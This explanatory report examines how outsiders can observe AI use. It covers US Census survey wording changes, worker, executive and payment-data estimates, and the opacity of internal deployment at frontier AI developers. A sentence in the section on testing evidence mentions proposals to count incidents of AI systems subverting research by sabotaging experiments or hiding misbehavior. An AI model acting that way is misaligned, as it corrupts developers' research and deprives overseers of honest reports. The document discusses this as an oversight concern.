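# How visible AI use is to outsiders, in businesses and inside AI developers

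## Who can observe AI use, and by what means

People outside an organization learn about its use of artificial intelligence (AI) from surveys, company statements, legal filings and, occasionally, accidents. How much they can learn depends largely on the kind of organization. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of US businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, some 17% to 20% reported that they had (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are also heavy users of AI, but for years outsiders knew only what these companies chose to tell them about that use. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University,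 brought together company staff, officials and academics to discuss how AI contributes to AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of the workshop, described the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence of AI systems that developers used internally before selling them, and found only a handful of examples. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before release. An academic paper described a test-writing tool that Meta ran only on its own platforms. An Anthropic employee had told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. In each case outsiders found out afterwards, and only because someone at the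 company decided to talk or publish. Developers have since released much more, partly because nobody else can supply the information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development.

### Adoption, internal deployment and AI research automation

An adoption rate is the share of businesses, or of workers, that report using AI in a stated period. The rate doesn't measure how much they use AI, so a firm where one accountant consulted a chatbot once may count the same as a firm that runs its customer service on AI.

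Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without release. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems that only the developing organization can use, as do Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find this too narrow. They include any model to which a developer gives "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can buy the same model. For example, a company may sell a model to the public and also have it write the code that trains the next one. Under the narrow definition, that work stops being internal deployment when the model goes on sale, even though the work itself hasn't changed. The narrow definition does,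 however, identify the systems that outsiders cannot test themselves.

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of the work of building AI, from coding to choosing experiments. The term covers the use of both released and unreleased models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work into four stages: finding and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. They treat automation as a matter of degree, ranging from a researcher using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing everything. Toner and colleagues define automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. Code that AI wrote without saving anyone time would therefore count as automation under the first definition but not the second. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed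 some programmers down. A developer that publishes the share of its code written by AI is reporting how much of the coding AI does, which doesn't establish how much faster the research goes.

### Whether, how intensively, and for what

Adoption rates show whether a firm or worker uses AI, but they are poor evidence of how much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a review for the Federal Reserve, includes a November 2025 household survey in which about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. The paper also raises the possibility that a few activities, such as software engineering, consume enough AI output to justify much of the investment in AI. If so, total use could be enormous even with a modest adoption rate.

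The purpose of use is even harder to establish, and much of what companies publish about it describes what AI could be used for. In *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, Balayn, Rao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 111 public documents from six developers, including marketing pages, technical documentation and research reports. They classified each statement as describing actual, potential or projected future use. The documents covered potential use about twice as often as actual use (80% against 39%) when describing what people do with AI, why and how. Many did not explain how the company reached its findings.

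Frontier developers are already known to use AI. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe confirmed that staff at these companies use it widely, often working with new models before the public can. Outsiders lack information on intensity and purpose, which adoption rates don't measure: how large a share of the research AI carries out, which decisions it takes part in, and how much of its output a person reviews.

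### Counting firms and counting employees

Even on the simple question of whether businesses use AI, two correct figures can lie far apart. A firm-weighted rate counts every business equally. An employment-weighted rate counts each business by its number of employees:

- firm-weighted rate = firms that use AI ÷ all firms
- employment-weighted rate = employees of firms that use AI ÷ employees of all firms

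Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 5 employees each and one has 955, for a total of 1,000. Only the large firm uses AI. The firm-weighted adoption rate is 1 in 10, or 10%, and the employment-weighted rate is 955 in 1,000, or 95.5%. Neither rate measures how many people use AI. The share of workers who use it could be 2%, if 20 of the large firm's employees do, or 95.5%, if all of them do, and both adoption rates would stay the same.

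The real US economy is lopsided in the same direction. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56.2% of workers, and large firms are also the most likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports a survey covering November 2025 to January 2026 in which 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. It also reports that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms. Since this is more than 18%, some firms have employees who use AI even though the firm reported no use in a business function. Allen regards the employment-weighted rate as a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. That seems right for tools the employer provides, but less so for chatbots that employees use through private accounts.

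Neither method of counting distinguishes frontier developers from other firms that use AI. A frontier developer in the Census sample would add one yes to the firm-weighted rate, the same as a five-person accounting office with a chatbot subscription.

### Observers and channels

Five kinds of observer can learn something about a firm's use of AI: the firm itself, the developer of the model it uses, a regulator, an independent evaluator, and the public, including journalists and academic researchers.

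A business is closest to its own AI use but does not see all of it. Allen reports that in the last four Census surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Managers miss some unsanctioned use, meaning employees' use of AI at work without their employer's knowledge or approval. A developer can observe use directly because requests to its model pass through its own systems. When Anthropic began publishing statistics drawn from its customers' conversations in February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* pointed out that only AI providers can directly see what people do with these tools. But each developer sees only the use of its own models, and many people use models from several developers.

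Regulators see what the law requires companies to disclose, and evaluators see what companies agree to show them. The public depends on what the others publish and on the traces that AI use leaves. Products on the market leave many traces, and Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors, all of which arise whether or not the developer cooperates. Internal deployment doesn't normally produce these signals. Regulators therefore face a circular problem, because they would need to know which internal systems exist in order to ask about them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

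Internal deployment also removes an observer. When an insurance company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, the insurer and Anthropic each have some of the information about that use, and a survey of insurers can serve as a rough check on Anthropic's statistics. When Anthropic uses Claude to build the next Claude model, it is both the user and the developer, so it holds all the records.

Information reaches outsiders through five main channels.

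| Channel | Who supplies the information | What it can show in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Managers or workers who answer questions | How widespread AI use is across many firms, whichever developer's models they use |
| Usage records | Developers, from logs of requests to their models | What people do with a particular model, and how often, without relying on memory |
| Legal disclosures | Companies with a duty to report | Facts that a company would otherwise keep to itself |
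| Inspection | Evaluators or officials with access to systems and staff | Whether a company's account of its AI use matches what it actually does |
| Incidents and leaks | Affected outsiders, employees, journalists, or the company after the event | Uses and failures that nobody had planned to disclose |

Balayn and colleagues distinguish self-reports, which record what people say they do, from behavioral evidence, which records what they did. Surveys are self-reports, and usage logs are behavioral evidence. Behavioral evidence is generally stronger, but the developer that owns the logs decides which tables to publish, so an outsider may have better reason to trust a mediocre survey whose questions and sample are public.

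### Six tests for the evidence

Six questions help in judging any figure or statement about AI use: what it covers, how use is defined, what incentives the party reporting it has, whether anyone can check it, who receives it, and how long after the fact it is reported.

Coverage is usually the easiest to establish. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the Census survey represents all US employer businesses except farms, so it leaves out self-employed people with no employees. Definitions take more care, and sometimes nobody has written one yet. Chan and colleagues would like developers to count the incidents in which AI systems subvert research, for instance by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehavior, but someone has to define subversion first.

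Incentives can lead companies to understate their AI use at one time and overstate it at another. Allen suggests that firms may have been reluctant to admit using generative AI soon after it became popular because they were still worried about security, whereas senior executives today may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. For AI developers, Toner and colleagues point to commercial secrecy and the temptation to release whatever supports a story that attracts investors. Charnock and colleagues add that a company which discloses how little its staff supervise its AI systems invites criticism from the public and regulators. Developers will therefore probably publish figures on output more readily than figures on unreviewed work. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider the incentive to mislead outright to be weak, because others can later hold published statements against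 the company. This deters companies only if the truth eventually comes out some other way.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can hardly confirm a report on internal use without access to internal models and the systems around them. The most substantial attempt so far to provide such access took place in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work with their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and that companies could redact what they had shared. METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering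 claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Access on these terms is much better than none, but it depends on the companies' continued agreement.

Information can be disclosed without being published, so it matters who receives it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and suggest reporting several of them confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. These include how computing power is split between research activities and how much AI is involved in high-stakes decisions. Charnock and colleagues likewise favor a general summary for the public and a detailed version for regulators and trusted evaluators. Under both proposals, officials would be much better informed, but the public only somewhat better informed.

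Reporting lag is the time between an event, or a use of AI, and its disclosure to the public. The lag is a few weeks for the Census survey; the Bureau had published an analysis of data up to May 3, 2026 by May 22. It was about six months for GPT-4. Toner and colleagues warn that information from inside companies tends to lag behind events, especially hiring figures, because AI could take over researchers' work before a company changes whom it hires. Charnock and colleagues propose a report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The tolerable delay depends on how fast the systems improve. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, when the public learns of a system that went into internal use six months earlier, the newest systems can handle tasks nearly three times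 as long.

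## The US Census survey and the effect of its wording

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the Census Bureau's biweekly questionnaire about sales, hiring, prices and, since September 2023, AI. According to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. One person answers online for the whole company, including its US subsidiaries.

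Answering is voluntary, and most businesses don't. In the 12 weeks from mid-November 2025 to early February 2026 about 117,000 responded, or roughly 10%, according to a poster accompanying *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. That comes to some 19,500 answers per round. If the sample were a simple random one and a quarter of businesses used AI, the margin of error at 90% confidence would be about half a percentage point:

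1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 19,500) ≈ 0.005

The Bureau's weighting probably makes the true margin of error somewhat larger, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between rounds is weak evidence of a real change.

Non-response is a more serious problem than sampling error. The Bureau corrects for it by grouping businesses by state, sector and size, and giving extra weight to the groups that respond less often. But it uses only three size classes, and the top one starts at 20 employees, which puts a firm of 20 people in the same size class as one of 20,000. The correction also doesn't help if, among otherwise similar firms, managers who are keen on AI are more likely to respond.

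Until the fall of 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau's survey asked businesses about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" Respondents could choose "yes", "no" or "do not know". The form gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* questionnaire (2025) defines AI to include any software that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, so a factory with an old image-recognition system and a law firm with a ChatGPT subscription could both truthfully answer yes.

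### The change of November 2025

Under the original wording, the adoption rate rose from 3.7% in the fall of 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Meanwhile, the Bureau was testing new questions through cognitive testing, in which interviewers ask people how they understand a question and arrived at their answer. The Bureau finished two rounds of these tests on June 20, 2025, according to *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (Bonney, 2025), a request to the White House budget office.

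The interviews revealed two problems with the old question, according to a Bureau note quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, but later in the conversation turned out to use AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or through features built into other software. Ramp, a financial software company, publishes a rival adoption index and had criticized the official figures for nearly a year, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the findings are the Bureau's own.

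On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking instead, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" The adoption rate rose from about 10% in the last round with the old wording to 17.3% in the first round with the new wording. Three rounds between them are missing because of a government shutdown, so the jump may include a little real growth, but it can't include much, since the rate had taken about two years to rise six points.

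The new question started a new series, and no published round has both wordings, so analysts can't directly convert the old figures into the new ones. EIG, a policy research group, compared September and November 2025 by sector and found that the effect of the wording differs by industry, so multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not work. Ramp reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it meant starting again and losing the trend from 2023 to 2025. The old series still shows how one narrow kind of use grew, so Ramp goes too far in saying that a new question makes earlier data essentially worthless. But the Bureau lacks a measure of how fast AI spread through the rest of the office in those two years, when chatbots were new.

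### A comparison with Europe

The European Union's statistics office, Eurostat, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries that approaches the subject differently. The form lists eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and firms report whether they use any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists at one of the US central bank's regional branches and their co-authors, uses the European answers to estimate how much the old American question missed. The calculation runs as follows:

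1. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in producing goods or services. The comparable EU average was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden were ahead of the United States.
2. In the EU, only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production. More of them use it for marketing and sales (35%), organizing business processes (31%) or accounting (23%).
3. The share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is therefore about five times the share that use it in production.
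4. If the same relationship held in the United States, about 34% of US firms would be using AI for some purpose, roughly the Dutch level.
5. When the Bureau changed its question, the measured rate was 17%, half the prediction.

The miss looks worse with newer data. Starting from the 10% measured in October 2025, the same method predicts 45.4%.

The authors consider two explanations. The first is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding those firms from the US data makes little difference. They find the second, the form of the question, more promising. A manager who answers no to a general question about AI may answer yes on seeing a familiar technology in a list. They note that two special editions of the US survey with more detailed questions produced higher rates.

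The multiplier may also have been too high. Together, the 10% and 17% imply that nearly 60% of American firms with AI were using it in production, compared with 21% in Europe. A real difference that large is hard to believe, and it seems more likely that many American respondents read "producing goods or services" broadly. An advertising agency that used AI to write slogans could reasonably count this as producing a service, while a European respondent might have put it under marketing. If so, the old question missed fewer firms than the European ratio suggests.

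Rewording the US survey question removed most of Europe's apparent lead in AI use. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gives the share of EU enterprises using AI as 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. European firms seemed twice as likely to use AI as US firms when compared with the old US figure of 10%, but only slightly more likely when compared with the new one. The EU figures also come from a survey that excludes the smallest firms and prompts the rest with a list.

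### How much of the gap with worker surveys is measurement

The St. Louis Fed analysis also calls the disconnect between AI use by workers and adoption by firms "mostly illusory", an effect of the Census survey's narrow question. Surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job when the Census survey put adoption at 5% to 7% of firms. Some researchers had concluded that firms were slow to adopt AI while their employees adopted it quickly.

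The new wording added seven points to the Census rate, but the last reading under the old wording was 25 to 30 points below the worker surveys. Counting employees instead of firms closes more of the gap. The employment-weighted rate in the winter of 2025–26 was 32%, only a few points below what workers report.

But that rate also counts employees who don't use AI themselves, and so does the broadest measure in the Census data. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that reported any use of AI by employees in work tasks account for 41% of employment. For those firms alone to produce the 35% to 40% found in worker surveys, between 85% and 98% of their staff would have to use AI, and hardly any workplace can have a rate that high. Unless the worker surveys greatly overstate AI use, many people use AI at firms whose managers answered "no" or "do not know". The authors are right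 that the old 5% to 7% was a poor guide to how many firms used AI, but part of the gap is real use that managers don't see or don't report.

### What businesses use AI for

Along with the new wording, the Bureau added a temporary set of questions, the AI supplement, which ran from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026. It covered 15 business functions and a range of employee tasks. The Bureau had also run an AI supplement two years before.

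Of the businesses that use AI, 57% reported using it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it to write or edit, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyze documents. Much of this is office work that respondents could easily have left out when the question was about producing goods or services.

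The supplement also asked about the effect on workers' tasks and jobs. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only supplemented what employees did. Among those that had handed over tasks previously done by employees, 71% said the number was small, although the form didn't define "small". Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers on total employment with those from the first supplement:

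| Effect of AI on the firm's total employment | Dec. 2023 to Feb. 2024 | Nov. 2025 to Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

In the newer questionnaire, firms that said they used AI in none of the functions skipped this question, so the percentages describe only AI users. Tabarrok adds that the answers were similar across firm sizes, which makes it less likely that the average hides job cuts at a few large employers. But in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census economists found that firms were more likely to report a decrease if they used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between employees' use of AI for individual tasks and job cuts. As long as most adopters use AI lightly, the heavy users will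 have little effect on the average.

### Current rates and a second rewording

The November 2025 wording lasted less than a year. Over that time the adoption rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to a table of every round in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The 24.6% figure covers the two weeks to October 4, 2026. Eleven months of growth added about as much to the rate as the change of wording had.

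On September 29, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). From October 19, the Census Bureau asked whether businesses "use Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The question's examples also differ from those of November 2025 and now include generative tools for marketing or coding, customer service agents, and forecasting or pricing.

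The first two rounds under this wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%. The second covers the two weeks to November 1 and is the source of the widely reported claim that a quarter of US businesses use AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the investment bank Goldman Sachs for that rate and for a rise of 0.4 points. The rise equals the difference between 25.0% and the last reading under the previous wording, so it appears to compare answers to two different questions. It is also small enough to be noise. The rate may rise another 3.2 points, since 28.2% of businesses expect to be using AI within six months. Such forecasts have recently been too low, and the current rate is 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months ago.

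It is not yet clear whether the new name confuses people. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" has risen to 13.9%, up from 10–11% in late 2025, but that nobody has established a link to the renaming. If there is one, some businesses that would have said yes are now unsure, and the 25.0% is slightly too low. A fair test needs at least one answer from each of the six panels, and the last panel won't finish its first round with the new wording until January 2027.

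Firm size makes a large difference. Willison averaged the last six rounds under the previous wording, up to October 4, 2026:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees, so the rate doesn't simply rise with size.

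AI use varies even more by industry. Goldman Sachs puts the rate for computing and publishing firms above 60%. The rate for health care and social assistance was 25.3% in the survey round ending November 1, close to the national rate. For broader sectors, a U.S. Census Bureau analysis of data to May 3, 2026 gives 39.7% for Information, which includes publishing, 33.9% for finance and insurance, and around 14% for retail. The sector figures leave out companies that operate in more than one sector, which are counted only in the national total. These companies are probably larger than average, and large firms use AI more, so the published sector rates may be somewhat low.

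### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

The survey's main question does not separate firms that are testing AI from those that have changed how they work with it. In the Dallas Fed's *Texas Business Outlook Surveys* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas executives said their firm used AI, but mostly in a testing phase or among a small share of employees. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) applies a stricter standard to some of the largest American companies and finds that in 2025 only 21% had integrated AI deeply into their business processes or used it to produce goods and deliver services. Official surveys can measure how heavily firms use AI. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff using AI, how often they use it, how much the business spends on it and how important the tools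 are to the business.

Autonomy is harder to measure because the US supplement asked whether AI performed a task or supplemented an employee, but not whether anyone checked the result. A retailer whose software approves refunds unsupervised could give the same answers as one where a clerk reviews each decision. The list of functions also doesn't show how much is at stake, because "finance and accounting" can mean sorting receipts or deciding who gets a loan. The form names ChatGPT, Claude and other products as examples but doesn't ask which ones a business uses, so the survey can't show how many firms depend on the same developer, or whether a firm uses a system that outsiders can't buy.

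This last gap matters most for frontier developers. They would tick "research and development" on the supplement, as would any company whose scientists use a chatbot to summarize articles. More detailed questions would inform the Bureau but not necessarily the public, because federal law forbids the Bureau from releasing answers in a way that could identify a business.

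## Why surveys of workers, executives and spending disagree

Allen compares four estimates of AI use in the United States in the last months of 2025. In the Census survey, which had recently broadened its question, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of workers, 41% used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives, firms that employ 78% of the workforce used some form of AI, and firms that employ 54% used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Separately, payment records show that 46.6% of the businesses that manage their spending through Ramp paid for an AI product in December 2025. These figures should differ because the sources count different things, but that doesn't explain the whole spread.

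### The survey of workers

The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020 and has covered generative AI since August 2024. About 5,000 people take part each quarter. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, recruits them from a panel of about 15 million people, who receive $1.65 to $2.75 per survey (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Because the panel is not a random sample, Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the country by sex, age, education, income and region, and the researchers weight the answers to remove the remaining differences. They also copied many questions from the government's Current Population Survey to compare results. The two surveys' results are close for hours worked, earnings and working from home, which Qualtrics had not tried to match.

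People who take online surveys for small payments may still be more enthusiastic about chatbots than other people, but two comparisons suggest that the effect is small. The survey's estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that selected home addresses at random and included people without internet access. Its figure for daily use at work in November 2025 was 12%, the same as in a fall 2025 survey of more than 22,000 workers by the polling company Gallup, which recruits its panel at random. North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) describes the Gallup survey.

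### The survey of executives

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty. Recruiters telephone executives to confirm their position and company, and the executives then answer online, without pay. In November 2025, 1,032 of them answered questions about AI. About 70% of the survey's respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, see this as a major advantage because Census respondents typically aren't executives and may not know what their company does with AI. In paid internet surveys of executives, impostors can make up more than 80% of the respondents.

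The form lists seven categories: text generation using large language models, visual content creation, data processing using machine learning, image processing using machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". A firm that ticks any of them counts as a user. A warehouse with a robot but no chatbot therefore counts toward the 78% but not the 54%.

### Weighting and the mix of firms

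Allen thinks the biggest cause of the spread is probably the unit counted, together with the mix of firms in each sample. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27.4% of the answers in the executives' survey but only 2.2% of those in the Census survey, and large firms use AI the most. The Census Bureau's own employment-weighted rate, 32%, provides a rough test of this explanation:

| Measure, late 2025 | Rate | Difference from the row above |
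|---|---|---|
| Census survey, counting every firm equally | 18% | |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | 32% | 14 points |
| Executives' survey, weighted by employment, language models only | 54% | 22 points |
| Executives' survey, weighted by employment, any listed technology | 78% | 24 points |

Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the lowest rate and the highest. The large number of big firms in the executives' sample doesn't explain the rest either. Allen reports that use of language models in that sample was similar in every size class except the largest, and averaged 46.4% when each firm counted equally. Even if all the firms with 250 or more employees used them, the rate among the others would be about 26%:

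(46.4 − 27.4) ÷ 72.6 ≈ 0.26

That is still above the Census rate for AI of any kind, so smaller firms in the Atlanta Fed's panel must either use AI more than those in the Census sample or answer differently.

Industry mix is no better an explanation of the gap between firms and workers, because the gap also exists within industries. In the information sector, 70% of workers used generative AI, while 37% of firms reported using AI. The rates were 48% and 13% in wholesale trade, and 21% and 8% in accommodation and food services.

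Even specialists sometimes misstate what a percentage measures. Yotzov and colleagues present the American 78% as a share of firms, but according to Allen it weights firms by employment; counting each firm in the sample equally gives 69.4%. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of regularly updated statistics, refers at one point to 49% of US organizations, but that is the share of employees who say their organization has integrated AI. The share of organizations is probably much lower.

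### Wording and minor use

The difference between 54% and 78% comes from firms that use robots, image processing or another listed technology but no language models. The Census definition of AI also covers many of these technologies, but the Census question, unlike the European one, has no checklist to prompt managers. Prompting probably also explains part of the difference between 32% and 54%. When the Census Bureau asked more specific questions about employees' tasks, the figure was 41%, still 13 points below the executives' figure for language models.

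Surveys also differ in how much use they require. The workers' question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", sets no time period, whereas the Census question covers the previous two weeks. This difference matters little, because 35.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, only 5.5 points below the share who reported using it at all.

Differences over what counts as use by a business matter more. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still be counting only substantial use, as the Bureau intended with its original question. An employee who has a chatbot polish an email would report using AI, but the manager might reasonably answer no for the company. If only daily users counted, the workers' rate would fall from 41% to 12%, below the Census rate for firms. These differences could therefore explain the whole gap between workers and firms, but nobody knows how much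 use managers require before they answer yes.

Much of the use behind the executives' answers is also light, which makes an adoption rate of 78% easier to believe. In the US survey, 35% of executives personally used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Yotzov and colleagues put the American executives' average at 1.7 hours a week, close to the 1.8 hours employees reported in a separate survey. About nine in ten US firms said AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity in the past three years.

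### Respondents who don't know or want to impress

If the 10% to 11% of Census respondents who answered "do not know" all worked at businesses that used AI, the rate of AI use would rise from 18% to 29% at most. These answers can therefore explain no more than about a sixth of the gap between the Census and the executives' survey, and probably much less.

Some employees guess when asked whether their organization has implemented AI. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in May 2025, when Gallup made employees choose between yes and no, 44% said yes. In August, when Gallup added a "don't know" option, 37% said yes, 40% said no and 23% said they didn't know, even though more employees were using AI by then. Only 7% of leaders chose "don't know", compared with 26% of employees who don't manage anyone, which supports the case for asking executives.

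Pressure on executives to report AI use may still inflate their answers, but no survey has measured by how much. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at US firms are more optimistic than employees about productivity, expecting AI to raise it by 2.3% over three years, whereas employees expect about 0.9%. But most of these executives also reported that AI had changed nothing so far, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to impress. Some executives may have wanted to look cautious instead, but that motive probably mattered more in the first years of chatbots than in late 2025.

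### Unsanctioned use

Estimates of unsanctioned AI use, often called shadow AI, range from a third to three-quarters of employees, mostly because surveys ask about different things. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organizations in 12 countries around the start of 2026 and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 used AI tools they had found themselves. But 52% said their employer supplied either no AI tools or only free public ones, and some of those employers may have been happy for staff to bring their own. A Boston Consulting Group survey covered by HRZone found that 54% of workers *would* use AI without approval, which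 doesn't measure how many do.

Unapproved AI use isn't always secret. MarketingProfs summarizes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans in which 59% used unapproved tools, but 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools. Other workers do hide their AI use. Nearly a third kept it secret from their employer, according to *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025), and some did so to keep an advantage over colleagues. Surveys would be more informative if they asked who introduced each tool. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that employers introduce from AI that employees adopt on their own. In its representative survey of nearly 10,000 German employees, 64% used AI tools, but only 20% did so frequently.

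A firm's answer about its AI use can be wrong even if the respondent is honest. North State Journal describes Gene Walinski, a Home Depot employee who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer questions about products he doesn't know well. A manager who checked the company's software contracts would not find this use. The manager's answer to a yes-or-no question would still be right if the company also used AI officially, but it would be wrong at a company with no official AI, and there may be many of these. Fortune (2025) reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. But a company counts toward the 90% even if only one employee used a personal account.

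Allen accepts that early workplace surveys found a good deal of unsanctioned use, but doubts that it still explains why surveys differ, because executives now report so much adoption themselves. If firms with 54% of the workforce acknowledge using language models, they have more than enough staff to account for the 41% of workers who use generative AI. But if all those workers were at those firms, about three-quarters of the firms' staff would be using it (41 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.76), which seems too high, given that Bick and colleagues find adoption above 70% in only one occupation in six. Allen's argument also relies on what executives know, and the more junior people who often answer the Census survey may know less.

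Gallup's figures give a minimum for AI use outside official adoption. In August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at work but only 37% said their organization had implemented it, so at least 8% were using AI without knowing of any official adoption. By August 2026 the figures were 53% and 49%, which lowers the minimum to 4%. The true share must be higher in both years, because many people at organizations with AI don't use it. The lower minimum fits Allen's view that employers are catching up with their staff, but the true share may not have fallen.

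### What payment records count

Payment data doesn't rely on people to remember or admit that they use AI. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, and its AI index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. When a business pays by card, invoice or bank transfer, Ramp's software checks the merchant's name and the items on the receipt or bill. If any item is an AI product or service, the business counts as an adopter for that month. According to TechInformed, qualifying spending includes chatbot subscriptions, coding tools, rented computing infrastructure, and tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge for API use.

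The adoption rate doesn't measure how much a business spends, so Ramp also publishes spending per employee. In September 2026, the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month. Among the top 1% of paying firms, the median was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. Yes-or-no surveys can't show this concentration, so the spending data is useful even if the adoption rate is flawed.

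That rate reached 55.9% in September 2026, 12.1 points higher than a year earlier and more than twice the Census rate. Ramp (2025) acknowledges that its customers may be more likely than other businesses to adopt AI. Firm size doesn't explain the difference, since 50.0% of Ramp's small customers paid for AI, while only 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees in the Census survey used it. The index covered just over 30,000 businesses in the spring of 2025, and some of the rate's increase may come from new customers who already paid for AI.

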